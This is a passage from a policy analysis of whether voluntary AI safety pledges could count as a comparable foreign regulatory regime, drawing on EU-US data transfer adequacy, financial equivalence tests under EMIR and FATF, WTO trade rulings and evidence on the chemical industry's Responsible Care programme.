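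The newest threat to the framework concerns the FTC, which enforces company promises, so it is more relevant to AI pledges than the surveillance cases are. Biometric Update's *Trump's firing of FTC members puts US-EU data transfers at risks* reported that President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. By statute, a president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". One of the two, Rebecca Slaughter, challenged her dismissal. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that this limit on removal was unconstitutional and overruled a 1935 precedent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

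The GDPR requires the Commission to consider whether a foreign country has an independent supervisory authority, and the 2023 decision cited the protection that the Supreme Court later removed. Talus (2026) raised this with the Commission in *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, on behalf of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national regulators. She asked the Commission to assess closely whether the ruling affected the framework. TACD (2026), an alliance of American and European consumer groups, asked the Commission to revoke the decision if American oversight was not independent enough.

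Schrems wants the Commission to plan an orderly repeal of the adequacy decision. noyb's *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026), a letter from the organisation he chairs, notes that the adequacy decision mentions the FTC more than 250 times and argues that no other American body could replace it. He thinks the conflict will outlast the present administration, because ending it would mean changing either the EU treaties, which require an independent supervisor, or the US constitution, which now forbids one.

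The officials in charge disagree. Duball reports that at the November conference, Greenstein saw no practical impact, because the FTC can still police companies' public commitments and its existing orders still stand. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission largely shared his confidence, although she described the matter as under "ongoing assessment". She stressed that the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access to data. *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data transfer redress*, an IAPP opinion piece by three specialists, also argues that the Data Protection Review Court need not fall if the FTC loses its independence.

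Klingvall's distinction may save the surveillance safeguards, but it does not help with company promises, which belong to the commercial side. Greenstein is right that the FTC has kept its legal powers, but a president who wanted to spare a favoured company could now dismiss the commissioners who insisted on pursuing it. It is unclear how much weight the CJEU would give to that possibility. IAPP's *Thought for the week* points out that the FTC's independence was not a significant issue in either of the earlier cases. Verfassungsblog, however, concludes that independence is a precondition for an adequacy decision, citing a 2010 ruling in which the CJEU required the EU's own data protection authorities to be independent of government even where they supervise only private companies.

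Verfassungsblog also suggests that the president could restore the independence of the FTC, or of the part that protects European data, by executive order, as Biden did for the bodies that oversee surveillance. It considers this unlikely. Trump has already removed Democratic members of those bodies, who say he violated the order meant to protect them, and any president can repeal such an order.

Skadden's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) says there is at least a reasonable possibility that the CJEU will strike down the 2023 decision when asked. Latombe's appeal may not settle the question, because the General Court judged the facts as they stood in 2023 and the appeal is on points of law. Schrems has been preparing a separate challenge based on the Supreme Court's ruling, but had not filed it by mid-November. That challenge might fare differently,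 since the CJEU held in Schrems I that a court examining an adequacy decision must also consider events after its adoption.

In 2023, almost any assessor would have expected the FTC's independence to last, because it rested on a federal statute and a precedent that had stood for nearly ninety years. A foreign government relying on American AI pledges would have to consider whether the developer might withdraw its pledge and whether the enforcer might lose its independence. The FTC would be the natural enforcer of those pledges too, so the second risk is the same one that now casts doubt on the Data Privacy Framework.

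### What carries over to AI pledges

Much of the legal structure could work for frontier AI. A developer can publish a safety framework as easily as a privacy policy, and Section 5 already covers deceptive claims about safety testing. A foreign authority could accept pledges only while a regulator actively enforces them, and review that decision at fixed intervals. It could also follow the EU's adequacy decisions for the United States, which cover only the companies that have signed up. It could then accept certain developers' pledges without finding that the United States as a whole had a comparable regime.

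The largest difference is in what companies promise. Every Safe Harbor company adopted the same principles, which the Commission assessed once, before accepting them, for thousands of companies. AI developers write their own safety frameworks, set their own thresholds and revise both. Anyone judging comparability would have to assess each framework separately and reassess it whenever the developer changed it.

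This difference matters more under deception law, which binds a company only to its own words. The FTC could fairly easily hold Larch, the hypothetical developer, to its promise to run specified tests and withhold any model that failed. If Larch had instead promised to withhold models it considered too dangerous, the FTC would have to prove what Larch thought. A developer can therefore reduce its risk under Section 5 by promising less. Safe Harbor avoided this problem by fixing the content of the promise in advance.

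Breaches of AI pledges are also harder to detect than misuse of personal data. People whose data a company misuses may notice and complain, and Safe Harbor gave them an independent body to complain to, yet many companies still fell short for years. A developer that skips a test for biological weapons capabilities harms nobody in particular, at least at first, and outsiders may never learn of it. To satisfy paragraph 81, a country relying on AI pledges would probably need independent testing, access for inspectors or strong protection for whistleblowers. An FTC that waits for complaints would not be enough. The FTC also tends to act after the event, which is reasonable for a misleading privacy policy but a poor way to prevent a catastrophe.

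Companies had a commercial reason to stay certified, because those that left the scheme lost the easiest legal way to transfer data from Europe. Most AI pledges offer no similar reward. A comparability decision could create one if developers that dropped their pledges then lost favourable treatment in the foreign market.

AI pledges could face a problem similar to the one that led the CJEU to invalidate Safe Harbor, because a pledge binds the developer but not its government. If American law required a developer to set aside its safeguards for national security, the developer would have to obey, and the foreign authority that had accepted the pledge would have no say. It is less certain that this would disqualify an AI pledge. The CJEU reviewed Safe Harbor strictly because privacy is an important fundamental right and many people were affected. An authority that compared AI regimes under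 a trade agreement or the rules of a club might have far more discretion.

Governments could remove the largest difference by agreeing on a common text before developers sign anything. The EU's code of practice is the nearest candidate. If an American developer publicly promised to follow the code's Safety and Security chapter everywhere, not only for models on the EU market, the FTC could judge the developer's conduct against a detailed text. The promise would resemble a Safe Harbor certification more closely than any company framework does. There would still be no common standard for acceptable risk, because the code lets each signatory decide how much risk to accept.

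## Equivalence tests in finance and trade

Financial regulators and trade tribunals have also had to judge foreign rules, including those for clearing houses, banks and shrimp boats. Like the EU's standard of essential equivalence for personal data, their tests leave a foreign country some choice of means, but they differ on how far those means must be legally binding.

### Foreign clearing houses

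A clearing house becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer in a financial market, so each side of a trade still gets paid if the other goes bankrupt. But the clearing house itself could fail and take many banks down with it. The EU regulates clearing houses under a 2012 regulation called EMIR. European banks also use clearing houses outside the EU, such as those in Singapore and Chicago, so EMIR includes a procedure for accepting foreign ones.

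Under Article 25(6), the Commission may declare a country's regime equivalent on three conditions:

- clearing houses there must comply with legally binding requirements equivalent to EMIR's;
- the authorities must supervise them effectively and enforce the rules on an ongoing basis;
- the country must have an effective equivalent system for recognising clearing houses from abroad.

The condition about binding requirements concerns legal force, so a purely voluntary commitment fails it however well the company behaves. When the European Commission considered Japan's rules for derivatives that do not go through a clearing house, it took advice from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator. According to the Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/684* (2019), ESMA had found no legally binding requirements in Japan on confirming contracts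 promptly, resolving disputes or exchanging collateral, among other matters. Banks in Tokyo may well have done these things anyway, but that would not have filled the gap. The Commission took later regulatory changes into account before it decided.

Even a country that meets all three conditions is not guaranteed access, because the European Commission "may" adopt a decision but does not have to. The Commission restated the conditions in a 2025 decision on the United Kingdom. It had set an earlier decision, from 2022, to expire in June 2025 so that the EU would have more time to build up its own clearing capacity. If a government turned its AI developers' pledges into law, whether that law counted as equivalent elsewhere might likewise depend partly on industrial policy.

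### How company rules became binding in Singapore

Not all binding requirements have to be in a statute, or even written by a government. The *Commission Implementing Decision of 30 October 2014* (2014) of the European Commission accepted Singapore's regime although the clearing houses had written much of the detail themselves. Singapore's statute and regulations set only high-level standards. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, had published a monograph explaining how it expected clearing houses to meet them. Each clearing house then adopted internal rules on matters such as membership and how to handle a member's default.

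This resembles a law that gives AI developers a broad duty and leaves the detail to their safety frameworks. The Commission treated the internal rules as a second tier of Singapore's legally binding requirements, because MAS had extensive control over them:

- it prescribed subjects that the rules had to cover;
- it received the rules, and any amendment, before they took effect, and could disallow, alter or supplement them;
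- its prior approval was necessary for changes to a clearing house's risk management, such as how much collateral members must post;
- it could ask the High Court to order a clearing house to follow its own rules, or revoke the clearing house's authorisation if it did not meet the regulator's requirements.

The statute also provided for penalties if a clearing house amended its rules so that they no longer met MAS's requirements. Every year, clearing houses had to report on how they had carried out their duties and submit a report from their auditors.

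The European Commission (2021) reasoned similarly about the United States, where clearing houses also write detailed rules within a general statute. It noted that these rules become legally binding once the Securities and Exchange Commission approves them. In both countries, it mattered little who had drafted the rules, because a clearing house had to obey them until the regulator agreed to a change.

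Few AI safety frameworks would meet that standard. A statute that makes a developer follow its own framework, as some American states now have, provides part of what the Commission found in Singapore. But if the regulator cannot reject a weak framework or block an amendment, the developer still controls how much the law requires. A purely voluntary framework lacks both the legal duty and the regulator's control. Country B, the hypothetical home of the developer Larch, could meet much of the EMIR condition by passing a short act requiring Larch to submit its existing promises to a regulator, keep them and ask permission before changing them.

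The Commission considered risk as well as legal form. ESMA had found a number of differences between Singapore's binding requirements and the EU's, but the Commission decided that they did not expose European banks to more risk, mainly because Singapore's market was so small. Over three years, the value of transactions cleared there was less than 1% of the value cleared in the EU member states that belong to the G10 group of economies. Because the risk was lower, less strict rules could reduce it to an equivalent level.

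Someone judging whether AI regimes are comparable could apply that reasoning to a country whose developers are far behind the frontier. It would help the United States less, because most frontier developers are there. Market size is also a poorer guide to danger in AI than in clearing, because a small company in a small country could train a model that helps attackers everywhere.

EMIR adds a second assessment for the foreign clearing houses that matter most to the EU's financial stability. Under Commission rules, ESMA can examine whether such a clearing house satisfies EMIR by complying with its home country's framework. If ESMA refuses to accept that it does, the Commission may reconsider its assessment of the whole country. A comparability scheme for AI could also assess developers one by one, but under EMIR the individual assessment supplements binding national rules rather than replacing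 them.

### What FATF counts as enforceable

The Financial Action Task Force, whose outcome ratings inspired part of the proposal to certify AI jurisdictions, defines a binding rule more precisely. Its recommendations call on countries to make banks and certain other businesses identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. Assessors from other countries and international bodies then evaluate what each country has done. A country with serious failings may end up on a public list, which makes foreign banks more cautious about dealing with it.

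FATF (2022) gives its assessors a methodology that it updated in February 2024 and, according to PwC's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance*, amended again in June 2026. Under the 2024 edition, a country must establish a few basic duties in law, including the principle that banks carry out checks on their customers. It can impose most of the detail through "enforceable means", a category that includes regulations, guidelines and instructions. Three criteria decide whether a document qualifies:

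- it must set out clear requirements in mandatory language;
- a competent authority must have issued or approved it;
- there must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive sanctions for non-compliance.

Under the criterion on language, "shall" and "must" count as mandatory. "Should" can count if the regulator and the regulated firms both demonstrate that the measure is in fact required and that firms are carrying it out. If a document only recommends or encourages a measure, assessors presume that it is not mandatory unless the country proves otherwise. Many AI safety frameworks mix definite promises with statements of what the developer intends or expects to do, and only the definite promises would come close to meeting this standard.

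A company pledge cannot meet the authorship criterion by itself. FATF's glossary limits competent authorities to public bodies and excludes self-regulatory bodies that represent a profession. A code written by the AI industry or by a single developer would therefore need a regulator's approval. This matches the Commission's decision on Singapore, where the clearing houses wrote the rules but MAS could reject them.

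FATF is more flexible about sanctions. They need not be in the same document as the requirement, provided the two are clearly linked. FATF also accepts penalties for breaking a broader duty, such as the duty to run a bank soundly, if the authority can punish an anti-money-laundering failure without proving an unrelated failing. A government relying on AI pledges might argue that its consumer protection law similarly provides penalties for breaking them.

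That argument is unlikely to succeed. Consumer protection law may not reach a developer that openly withdraws its promise, and the FTC's usual order after a first breach may not deter a company in a close race with rivals. FATF looks for satisfactory evidence that authorities have applied sanctions in practice, and few if any authorities could yet provide such evidence for AI pledges.

The Commission has approved the EU's code of practice, and its signatories make fairly definite commitments, but the fines attach to the AI Act's duties and not to the code. The code alone might therefore fail FATF's criteria. This would not much affect the EU's overall result, because the Act already contains the essential duties.

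### Separate ratings for law and effectiveness

FATF rates a country's legal rules and their results separately. Technical compliance ratings cover the laws, the institutions and the powers of the authorities. Effectiveness ratings cover the eleven outcomes that a good system should achieve, each rated from low to high. FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* lists both sets of ratings by country, so a reader can see whether a state with good laws gets poor results from them.

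Several of the methodology's instructions to assessors would suit frontier AI. Assessors start from a country's own assessment of its risks but must not accept it uncritically, and they are told to prefer several credible sources for contextual information. They give more weight to the sectors where the risk is greatest. Someone assessing frontier AI developers this way would want evidence beyond the developers' own reports, and would not let twenty careful small developers outweigh a careless large one. Assessors also consider conditions such as political stability and an independent judiciary, because the lack of them can undermine a good law.

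Separate marks would allow Country B some credit for Larch's record without treating that record as a law. Country C, which copied a strict statute but hired nobody to enforce it, would score higher on technical compliance than on effectiveness. FATF recognises that a country's context may explain why its effectiveness is better or worse than its technical compliance would suggest, but it warns assessors not to let context excuse poor implementation.

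Country B might still score lower on effectiveness than its supporters hoped. FATF asks how far the "legal and institutional framework is producing the expected results". If Larch tests its models because its founders care about safety, the government's framework has little to do with the good results, and an assessor could reasonably give the country a low mark. The government would have a better case if a public institute ran the tests and Larch regularly changed its plans in response to the results.

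### Shrimp, turtles and comparable effectiveness

Shrimp trawlers often catch sea turtles, which drown in the nets. From 1987 the United States issued regulations requiring its own trawlers to use turtle excluder devices, which let turtles escape, or to limit how long they towed their nets. In 1989 Congress passed Section 609, which banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that could harm sea turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

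A country could avoid the ban by obtaining one of two kinds of American certificate, which the WTO Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, described in its 1998 report. The first was for countries whose fishing posed no threat to turtles, much as a state without frontier developers might need no frontier AI law. The second required a regulatory programme comparable to the American one and a comparable rate of accidental turtle capture.

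On paper this was already close to an outcome test, and the Appellate Body accepted that the law served conservation. It objected to how American officials applied the law. They required exporting countries to adopt essentially the American programme, built around the same device, without asking whether another approach might protect turtles equally well in local conditions. They even refused shrimp caught with the approved device if it came from the waters of an uncertified country. The Appellate Body thought this suggested that the United States cared more about getting other governments to adopt its rules than about how the shrimp had been caught.

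Procedure and diplomacy also counted against the United States. Countries applying for certificates had no formal chance to be heard and received no written reasons when officials turned them down. The United States negotiated a turtle convention with countries in the Caribbean and western Atlantic, and gave several of them three years to introduce the devices. Other countries got only about four months and no serious negotiations. The Appellate Body concluded that the United States was applying the ban in an arbitrary and unjustifiable way, so trade law did not protect the measure despite its legitimate aim.

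The United States kept the ban but revised its guidelines. The new guidelines allowed a country to obtain a certificate without requiring the same device if it showed that it had implemented and was enforcing a programme of comparable effectiveness. Malaysia objected that the United States was still imposing its own standards on others. The WTO Appellate Body rejected Malaysia's appeal in 2001 (Pruzin 2001). It said that making imports depend on policies chosen by the importing country "may, to some degree, be a common aspect" of the exceptions in trade law, and found that a test of comparable effectiveness left exporting countries enough freedom to choose a programme suited to their own conditions.

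The 2001 ruling also clarified that the United States had to make comparable efforts to negotiate with different groups of countries, but did not have to reach an agreement with each of them, since that would have given every negotiating partner a veto. The dispute panel had been willing to credit American work on a South-East Asian memorandum whether or not it was legally binding. That finding was about diplomatic effort, and it does not mean that a non-binding company promise can replace a regulatory programme.

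### Would a pledge count as comparably effective?

A government that relied on AI pledges could make a reasonable case from the shrimp rulings. An importing country that would consider only a close copy of its own statute might be repeating the mistake American officials made in the 1990s. The Appellate Body was also troubled that officials turned away shrimp caught exactly as American law required, merely because the waters belonged to an uncertified country. On the same reasoning, Larch could argue that it runs the tests Country A requires and should not lose its market because its own legislature has done nothing.

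However, the Appellate Body approved a comparison between regulatory programmes in 2001, and the revised American guidelines expected the exporting government to enforce its programme. The Appellate Body's reasoning does not require an importing country to accept private promises that no authority supervises. Country A could also argue that legal force is part of effectiveness, because a precaution that a company is free to abandon offers less protection than one it must maintain. A government relying on pledges could probably demand a fair hearing and reasons for any refusal, but it would have no right to approval.

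Measurement would also be difficult. American officials could compare rates of accidental turtle capture, which happens often enough for observers to count. Country A would have no such count for AI disasters, so it would have to judge the precautions directly. Officials could honestly doubt whether a pledge works, but a government could also use that doubt as a pretext for protectionism.

A tribunal might not use the same exception. The United States defended its ban under the exception for conserving exhaustible natural resources, which also requires restrictions at home. A government that banned an AI product would more naturally invoke either the exception for protecting human life or health, which would require it to show that the ban was necessary, or the exception for national security. The rule against arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination also applies to the health exception,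 but the national security exception is in a separate provision without that wording.

### Accepting foreign technical regulations

Article 2.7 of the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT Agreement) requires members to give "positive consideration" to accepting other members' technical regulations as equivalent, even if these differ from their own. The importing country must be satisfied that the foreign regulations adequately fulfil the objectives of its own. It has to consider the matter in good faith, but the decision is largely its own.

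Article 2.7 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade combines an outcome test with a requirement of legal force. It compares regulations by their objectives, so a foreign regulation can take a different route to the same result. But it covers only technical regulations, which an annex defines as documents with which "compliance is mandatory". A voluntary AI safety framework therefore falls outside it. The annex uses the word "standard" for a document from a recognised body with which compliance is not mandatory. A framework that a developer wrote alone probably does not qualify as a standard either, because a company is unlikely to count as a recognised body in the agreement's sense.

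The line between mandatory and voluntary is less sharp than the definitions suggest. In a 2012 dispute over American "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, the Appellate Body held that the labelling rules were a technical regulation, even though companies could sell tuna without a label, because American law set the only conditions under which anyone could make a claim about dolphin safety. By analogy, a government might allow developers to advertise a model as safety-tested only if they followed an official standard. The standard would be mandatory for any developer that chose to use the label. Ordinary AI pledges do not legally restrict what other companies may claim.

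Article 6.1 of the agreement, which covers procedures for checking whether a product conforms to the rules, might help developers more. Members must, whenever possible, accept the results of other countries' procedures if they are satisfied that these give equivalent assurance. If Country B had a competent testing institute, Country A might accept its finding that Larch's model met Country A's requirements. Larch would save the cost of a second test, but Country A's law would still apply to the model.

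### AI as a service

These trade rules may not apply to most frontier AI. The TBT Agreement and the treaty behind the shrimp dispute concern trade in goods. Newer agreements often keep that limit. The UK government's *UK-India CETA Chapter 7 Technical Barriers to Trade*, for example, adopts the TBT definitions and covers measures that may affect trade in goods between the two countries. A robot with an AI model inside is a good, but a customer who sends questions to a model in a foreign data centre is probably buying a service. Downloaded model files are harder to classify, and WTO members have long disagreed about how to treat products delivered electronically.

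Services come under a separate treaty, the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). It also has exceptions for measures such as those necessary to protect human life or health, and similarly bars arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination, so a tribunal might well apply some of the reasoning about turtles. But GATS has no equivalent of Article 2.7. Its Article VII lets a country recognise another's licences, certificates or requirements, by agreement or on its own initiative, but the country must give other interested members an adequate opportunity to show that theirs deserve recognition too. Article VII was written with the licensing of service suppliers in mind, and it is unclear how it would apply to safety rules for an AI model.

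A country's obligations to foreign AI services also depend on its schedule of commitments, which many governments wrote in the 1990s. A government could therefore have a good argument about comparable effectiveness but no commitment on which to base it. A WTO case is also less of a practical threat because the Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019. For cloud-based AI, the shrimp rulings are better evidence of how a fair test might work than of what the law would require.

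### Legal force or effectiveness

None of these tests requires a foreign country to copy the rules word for word, but all require more than good intentions. EMIR requires effective enforcement, FATF rates results, and the revised shrimp guidelines called for a working programme. Each test also examines what a government has done. The Commission considered the conduct of Singapore's clearing houses within a regime that MAS controlled, and American officials certified countries rather than fishing companies.

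The tests conflict over precautions that work but are not mandatory. Under EMIR, a good record cannot make up for the lack of legal force. FATF would mark the country down on technical compliance and assess its results separately. The shrimp rulings made comparable effectiveness the central question, so the lack of a particular legal form would matter mainly as evidence of whether the protection worked and would last.

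The tests differ partly because financial regulators and WTO judges have different concerns. A financial regulator that accepts a foreign regime gives up some of its own control and wants to know that someone else can step in before a crisis. WTO judges were restraining a powerful importer that might use safety or conservation as a pretext, so they distrusted rigid demands about form. A country could respect both concerns by requiring binding AI rules from foreign governments, explaining why it thinks promises are too easy to withdraw, and letting each government choose the kind of law.

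Frontier AI is more like clearing than shrimp fishing in the respect that matters most here, which is how soon failures become visible. Turtle deaths are frequent enough to reveal within a season or two that a programme is failing, and the fishery can then correct it. A clearing house may look sound for decades and then fail in a week, and a developer's record without incidents is similarly weak evidence that it is ready for a dangerous model. This favours the financial approach, which gives the regulator its powers before anything goes wrong. The shrimp rulings are still useful for checking how the judge applies such a test, particularly if the foreign government has binding rules that look different from the judge's own.

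## Responsible Care in the chemical industry

Under an outcome test, AI developers' pledges could count as a comparable regulatory regime only if there is evidence that pledges change what companies do. Most AI pledges are too recent to provide much evidence. The chemical industry has run a similar scheme, Responsible Care, since the 1980s, and researchers have compared its members' pollution and accidents with those of chemical companies outside it.

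The chemical industry set up Responsible Care because it had lost the public's trust. In 1984 a chemical leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and other companies' reputations suffered too. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) describes a survey by Dow Canada from the early 1980s. People living within six kilometres of a Dow plant had opinions about Dow itself, but those further away judged it by the industry as a whole, so Dow could not repair its image alone. Canada's chemical trade association made a statement of principles a condition of membership in 1984. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted its own version in 1989.

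### What members promised

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the first large statistical study of Responsible Care, reports that the scheme's American members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes covered matters such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and planning for emergencies with local residents.

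The codes listed actions for companies to take but set no level of performance. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes the same approach to accidents. Managers had to assess the risks, write an emergency plan and train their staff, but they did not have to use any particular safety technology. The EU's code of practice for AI similarly does not set a level of acceptable risk.

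Early members faced few consequences for doing nothing. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, explains that companies had no deadline at first, and that only the consultant who compiled the results knew how each company was doing. In 1996 the association set a deadline of the end of 1999 and began giving the names of laggards to a committee of its board. One board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure that followed, but the association said it had never expelled anyone.

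The association had reasons to be lenient with members that broke the agreement. Antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish each other for breaking a collective agreement. Trade associations also depend on their members' fees, and a company that quits still benefits from much of their lobbying.

### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox studied 3,606 American chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. The data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a public register to which plants above a certain size must report their releases of listed chemicals. Membership in Responsible Care grew from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and members owned about a third of the plants.

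King and Lenox weighted emissions by toxicity, giving more weight to chemicals that require an emergency report after a smaller spill. A pound of arsenic therefore counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Because large plants emit more than small ones, King and Lenox also compared each plant's emissions with a prediction based on its size and branch of the industry. A company counted as improving if its plants' emissions fell relative to these predictions from one year to the next.

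The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but Responsible Care members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was small, about 0.045 standard deviations a year, and the statistical model explained less than 7% of the variation in improvement.

Companies chose whether to belong, which makes these figures hard to interpret. The scheme would look worse than it was if companies whose plants were hardest to clean up tended to join, and better if companies that already planned to cut pollution did. King and Lenox tried to remove such differences by measuring how each company's performance changed when it joined or left. The estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant, partly because few companies changed status. King and Lenox were more confident that membership had not helped than that it had done harm.

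Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with self-selection by using instrumental variables, which make a company more likely to join but do not directly affect pollution at the plant under study. For companies with several plants, they used the characteristics of the other plants. Suppose regulators in New Jersey force Dow to clean up a plant there. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, because it has to cut some pollution anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing has changed there. For companies with one plant, they used other factors, such as whether the company had belonged to the association before Responsible Care existed.

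Their final results, published in 2013, covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership in Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the scheme. Pollution across all the plants fell by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of reductions.

The exact figure is somewhat uncertain. In an earlier draft with fewer plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no average effect on pollution per employee in most of their calculations, and a 7–9% increase in air pollution per employee in a few. The method also assumes that cleaner processes do not spread between a company's plants. But if Dow took new technology from New Jersey to Louisiana, membership would look better than it was, so this flaw would not explain the bad result. Neither pair of researchers found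 that membership made the average member cut pollution faster.

### Did members have fewer accidents?

The same two economists reached a much more favourable conclusion about safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They examined 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership reduced the likelihood of an accident by 69.3%, or about three fewer accidents a year for every 100 plants. Responsible Care may therefore have worked well in reducing accidents, the problem that led the industry to create it.

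This finding depends heavily on the statistical model. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, counts only accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital, according to slides on the study. Member plants had more of these accidents than other plants, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. The model estimated that members' plants were hazardous enough to have had a rate of 4.31 without the scheme. This result was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than researchers usually use. A simpler method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

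If the effect is real, incentives probably explain the difference between accidents and pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that preventing accidents saves a company money on liability and insurance, and that companies can do much of this work cheaply once senior managers pay attention. Workers also want to avoid being hurt. Cutting pollution often requires expensive equipment, and companies may gain little from reducing chemicals that the law does not restrict.

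AI developers' incentives vary in much the same way. A developer whose agent breaks into another company's systems faces embarrassment and possibly a lawsuit, so it has some reason to keep a pledge to prevent such break-ins. But if strangers use its model to make a biological weapon, the developer may bear only a small part of the harm. An assessor who found that developers kept their pledges to prevent break-ins should not readily assume that they would keep pledges to prevent weapons misuse when doing so became expensive.

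### Certification by outsiders

*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that government rules covered 75% of Responsible Care's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988. In 2002 the association overhauled the scheme and required members to be certified by independent auditors. The new system began in 2005, and every member had to complete its audits by the end of 2007.

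Responsible Care later made third-party certification compulsory, an obvious remedy for the weaknesses that King and Lenox had identified, but two studies did not find that it improved results. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare how emissions changed at member and non-member plants after the requirement began. They found no statistically significant effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison of accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect. Both studies accounted for self-selection.

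Certification may still have had some benefit. Serious accidents are so rare that a study can easily miss a moderate improvement, and if the scheme had already made plants much safer in the 1990s, auditors had less left to improve. The emissions result is more likely due to what the auditors certified. They checked that a company had a system for setting and pursuing goals, but the scheme still did not limit the company's emissions. Similarly, an auditor of an AI safety framework could confirm that a developer followed its own procedure for approving a model, even if the procedure approved models that were too dangerous.

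The American Chemistry Council publishes more encouraging numbers. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) lists a 6% fall in members' hazardous air pollutants since 2017, along with larger falls in several other emissions relative to output. It gives no figures for non-members, so readers cannot tell whether members improved faster. The council could have published even better numbers in the 1990s, when emissions were falling quickly across the industry, even though members were lagging behind.

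### Why a pledge might make things worse

King and Lenox explain the poor results by two kinds of opportunism. Weak performers have the most to gain from joining, because campaigners, lawsuits and inspectors are most likely to target them, and membership makes them look like everyone else. After joining, any company can adopt the codes on paper without doing the work they require. Both kinds of opportunism depend on outsiders being unable to tell good members from bad ones.

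There is limited evidence that weak performers sought out Responsible Care. Members in 1990 had higher emissions than their size and branch of industry would predict, but the scheme was compulsory for companies already in the association, and many of them had probably joined it for other reasons. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are better evidence. They were also dirtier than companies that stayed out, though by a smaller margin, and King and Lenox saw no sign of dirty companies rushing to join.

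The later study fits better with companies slackening after they joined. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to remove the effect of which companies joined, so if they succeeded, membership itself caused the extra 15.9% in pollution. Companies may have felt less pressure to cut pollution once they could point to the scheme. If so, an unchecked pledge in a foreign AI regime could be worse than no pledge, because it would reassure people who would otherwise have asked questions.

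King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect one another. The political scientist Joseph Rees credits the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. He called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. King later argued more generally, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective schemes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance.

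### The case for the scheme

Comparing the average performance of members and non-members could understate the benefit of a voluntary scheme, because the scheme may also improve companies that never join, for example by spreading good practices. King and Lenox found that the industry as a whole improved faster after 1989, with the gain concentrated among non-members, and suggested that Responsible Care might have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. But Lenox attributed the industry's long-term improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

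The Canadian scheme gives this argument more support. Its members' total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, fell by 63% between 1992 and 1999 while their output grew. Moffet and colleagues acknowledge that compulsory reporting and legal limits contributed. But the members and outsiders they consulted, including officials and environmental advocates, agreed that Responsible Care helped ensure that every member made cuts, when otherwise only a few leaders might have. Canada's association had introduced external verification by 1994, about a decade before the American one, and had asked a company to leave for neglecting its duties to the public.

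A scheme can also prepare companies for legislation. When American law came to require most of what Responsible Care asked for, members should have found it easier to comply. But the Canadian association openly hoped that voluntary action would forestall restrictive regulation. If a pledge delays a law by ten years, the harm from the delay may outweigh the benefit of easier compliance, and none of these studies measured that trade-off.

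### Measuring a catastrophe that has not happened

Researchers could evaluate Responsible Care because American law already required plants to report toxic releases, whether or not they were members. King and Lenox warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries. They measured emissions rather than accidents because accidents were too rare to reveal much about a company. Frontier AI has no comparable public register of how close each model came to helping someone build a weapon.

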